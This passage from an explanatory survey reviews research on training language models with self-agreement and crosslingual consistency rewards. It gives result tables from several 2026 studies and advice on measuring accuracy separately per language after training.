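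The number of training problems also affects stability. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more, rewards rose while accuracy fell. They then trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems, yet its accuracy on two competition tests still improved. They think that training on so few problems only slightly changes how the model behaves on others, and that becoming more decisive helps where its preferred answer is already right.

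The effect of wrong rewards also depends on whether they push the model in the same direction. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of rewards share a component. Unrelated wrong answers may largely cancel out, but a repeated mistake, such as always skipping a step, would not. Errors that recur across languages often have a common cause, so they may do more harm than the random errors of a vote.

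No published experiment appears to have continued training on agreement between languages until accuracy collapsed. Elhady and colleagues stopped after 160 steps, while agreement was still rising, and suggest that more training could bring further improvement. The single-language results are a reason to doubt this, because agreement can keep rising long after accuracy has begun to fall.

A reward that does not depend on the model's own preferences avoids this problem. He et al. point to tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, one can run a program against tests or substitute a proposed solution into an equation. These checks remain reliable as the model changes, but many ordinary questions cannot be checked this way.

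### Training for consistency between answer options

In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) present another method, mainly for questions with a fixed list of possible answers. The basic version multiplies the probabilities the original model gives each answer in two languages, rescales the products to add up to 100%, and trains the model towards the result in both languages. It doesn't use gold labels.

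| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Swahili | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Trained towards | 77% | 13% | 10% |

The language in which the model is more confident largely decides the result. This works if the model is usually less confident when it is wrong, as Liu, Qi and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, a translated test of academic subjects. But if the model is confident in English that the answer is option A, and A is wrong, the same calculation spreads the mistake to Swahili.

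They compared this method with CALM, an earlier method that takes the majority answer across languages and trains the model to prefer it. The table shows the changes, in points, after training on 12 languages with MMMLU. They measured consistency with RankC, which compares the order in which a model ranks the options in each language.

| Model | Consistency, new method | English accuracy | Other languages' accuracy | Consistency, CALM | English accuracy | Other languages' accuracy |
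|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

The new method raised both consistency and accuracy for all five models. CALM also made every model more consistent, but made three of them less accurate in English and in the other languages. Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to languages the models handle poorly, whose nearly random answers make the vote less reliable. That can't be the whole explanation, because they had already left out Swahili and Yoruba, in which most of the models did no better than guessing.

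Even when consistency and accuracy both rise, we can't infer the size of the gain in accuracy from the gain in consistency. After training on only 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B became about 11 points more consistent in both anatomy and college mathematics. Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 points in anatomy and 12.4 in college mathematics.

An experiment with English and Swahili gives the clearest warning. Consistency was 49.4 before training. The method has a setting that controls how far each language moves towards the other. The researchers tried weighting the two languages equally, then making each one the anchor, which shifts more of the changes to the other language. With English as the anchor, 19% of the English answers and 54% of the Swahili ones changed. With Swahili as the anchor, the figures were 34% and 45%.

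| Setting | Consistency after | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight | 59.2 | −4.8 | +2.3 |
| Swahili as anchor | 59.5 | −11.7 | +0.2 |
| English as anchor | 56.6 | about 0 | +4.2 |

Choosing the setting with the highest consistency would have meant choosing the worst one. Using Swahili as the anchor gave slightly more consistency than the other settings, but it lowered English accuracy by almost 12 points and brought almost no benefit in Swahili. Using English as the anchor gave the lowest consistency and the highest accuracy.

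Liu, Qi and colleagues also warn that strict consistency could erase legitimate differences between languages and cultures. A model trained to give the same emergency number in every language would be less useful, because the number varies by country.

### Consensus on cultural questions

When a question has no single right answer, accuracy can't show whether consistency training has done harm. Resck and colleagues trained models on everyday cultural questions, such as which sport is most popular, after removing any mention of a country. They want a given user to get the same answer in every language.

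They ask the model each multiple-choice question in eight languages and take its most common answer as the consensus, provided that answer appears in at least two languages and there is no tie. They then train the model to prefer the consensus to its original answer in each language where the two differed. In languages where its answer already matched the consensus, the model learns to prefer the consensus to a randomly chosen alternative. To stop a few languages from dominating, they balance how often the model has to change its answer in each language.

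Consistency, measured by a version of Fleiss's kappa, rose for all three models. It went from 0.31 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.41 to 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.58 to 0.66 for Gemma-2-27B. The models also became more consistent when they answered in their own words.

Resck and colleagues separately tested whether the models still knew facts about particular countries and adapted their answers to a user's stated nationality. A model that gives a Mexican user the typical American answer in every language is consistent but ignores what it knows about the user. Qwen changed little on these tests, and Gemma lost between 1.6 and 2.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B lost more, as the table shows.

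| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | Consensus training | Softer consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers fit the user's stated nationality | 49.9% | 43.1% | 48.2% |
| Cultural knowledge, countries in the training data | 69.8% | 62.0% | 67.9% |
| Cultural knowledge, other countries | 62.2% | 56.7% | 60.3% |

The softer version gives more weight to languages where the model is confident and skips questions where the top two answers are close. It recovered most of the losses without a significant change in consistency. Someone looking only at a rise in kappa would have missed both the losses and the recovery.

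A consensus can also favour one country. American answers were up to 4.1 points more common among the consensus answers than among the untrained models' own answers, but this bias did not carry over to the trained models. Resck and colleagues recommend this training only when the user's stated identity determines which culture the answer should reflect. They also advise checking which countries a model's answers favour before releasing it.

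### What to measure after training

Once training has rewarded agreement, a high agreement rate mainly shows that the training worked, and is no longer independent evidence that the answers are right. Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the random error of a small vote from the bias that remains when the model's usual answer is wrong, and concludes that this bias generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

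The trained model also needs a new labelled sample, like any new version of a model. In the calculation with 80% English accuracy, 92% of matching answers and 25% of differing ones were right before training. Applying those rates to the new agreement of 96% gives an estimated Swahili accuracy of 90%, but the true accuracy is 80%.

A language left out of training does not provide an independent check. When Elhady and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on only Bengali and French, its accuracy in the languages left out rose by an average of 18.2 points. Training may spread mistakes to those languages too.

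The main measure should be accuracy on labelled questions not used in training, reported separately for each language, including the pivot. An average across languages can hide losses such as those in Swahili for Qwen2.5-7B and in English for the 1.5B model. Marking answers to the same questions before and after training also shows how many right answers the model lost. If Swahili accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the model may have corrected 10 answers in 100 and lost none, or corrected 25 and lost 15. Some of the lost answers are likely to be rescues, which training towards the pivot tends to remove.

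The evaluator should use part of the labelled set to decide when to stop training, since the reward can keep rising after accuracy starts to fall. Final accuracy should be measured on different questions. At each checkpoint, the evaluator should read some complete solutions and count how often the model gives its most common final answer across different questions. These checks make it easy to spot a model that has learned to answer 0 to everything, even before anyone marks its answers.

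To measure the agreement reward's effect, the evaluator needs a comparison model that had the same training without it. Zhao and colleagues' first-stage model serves this purpose.
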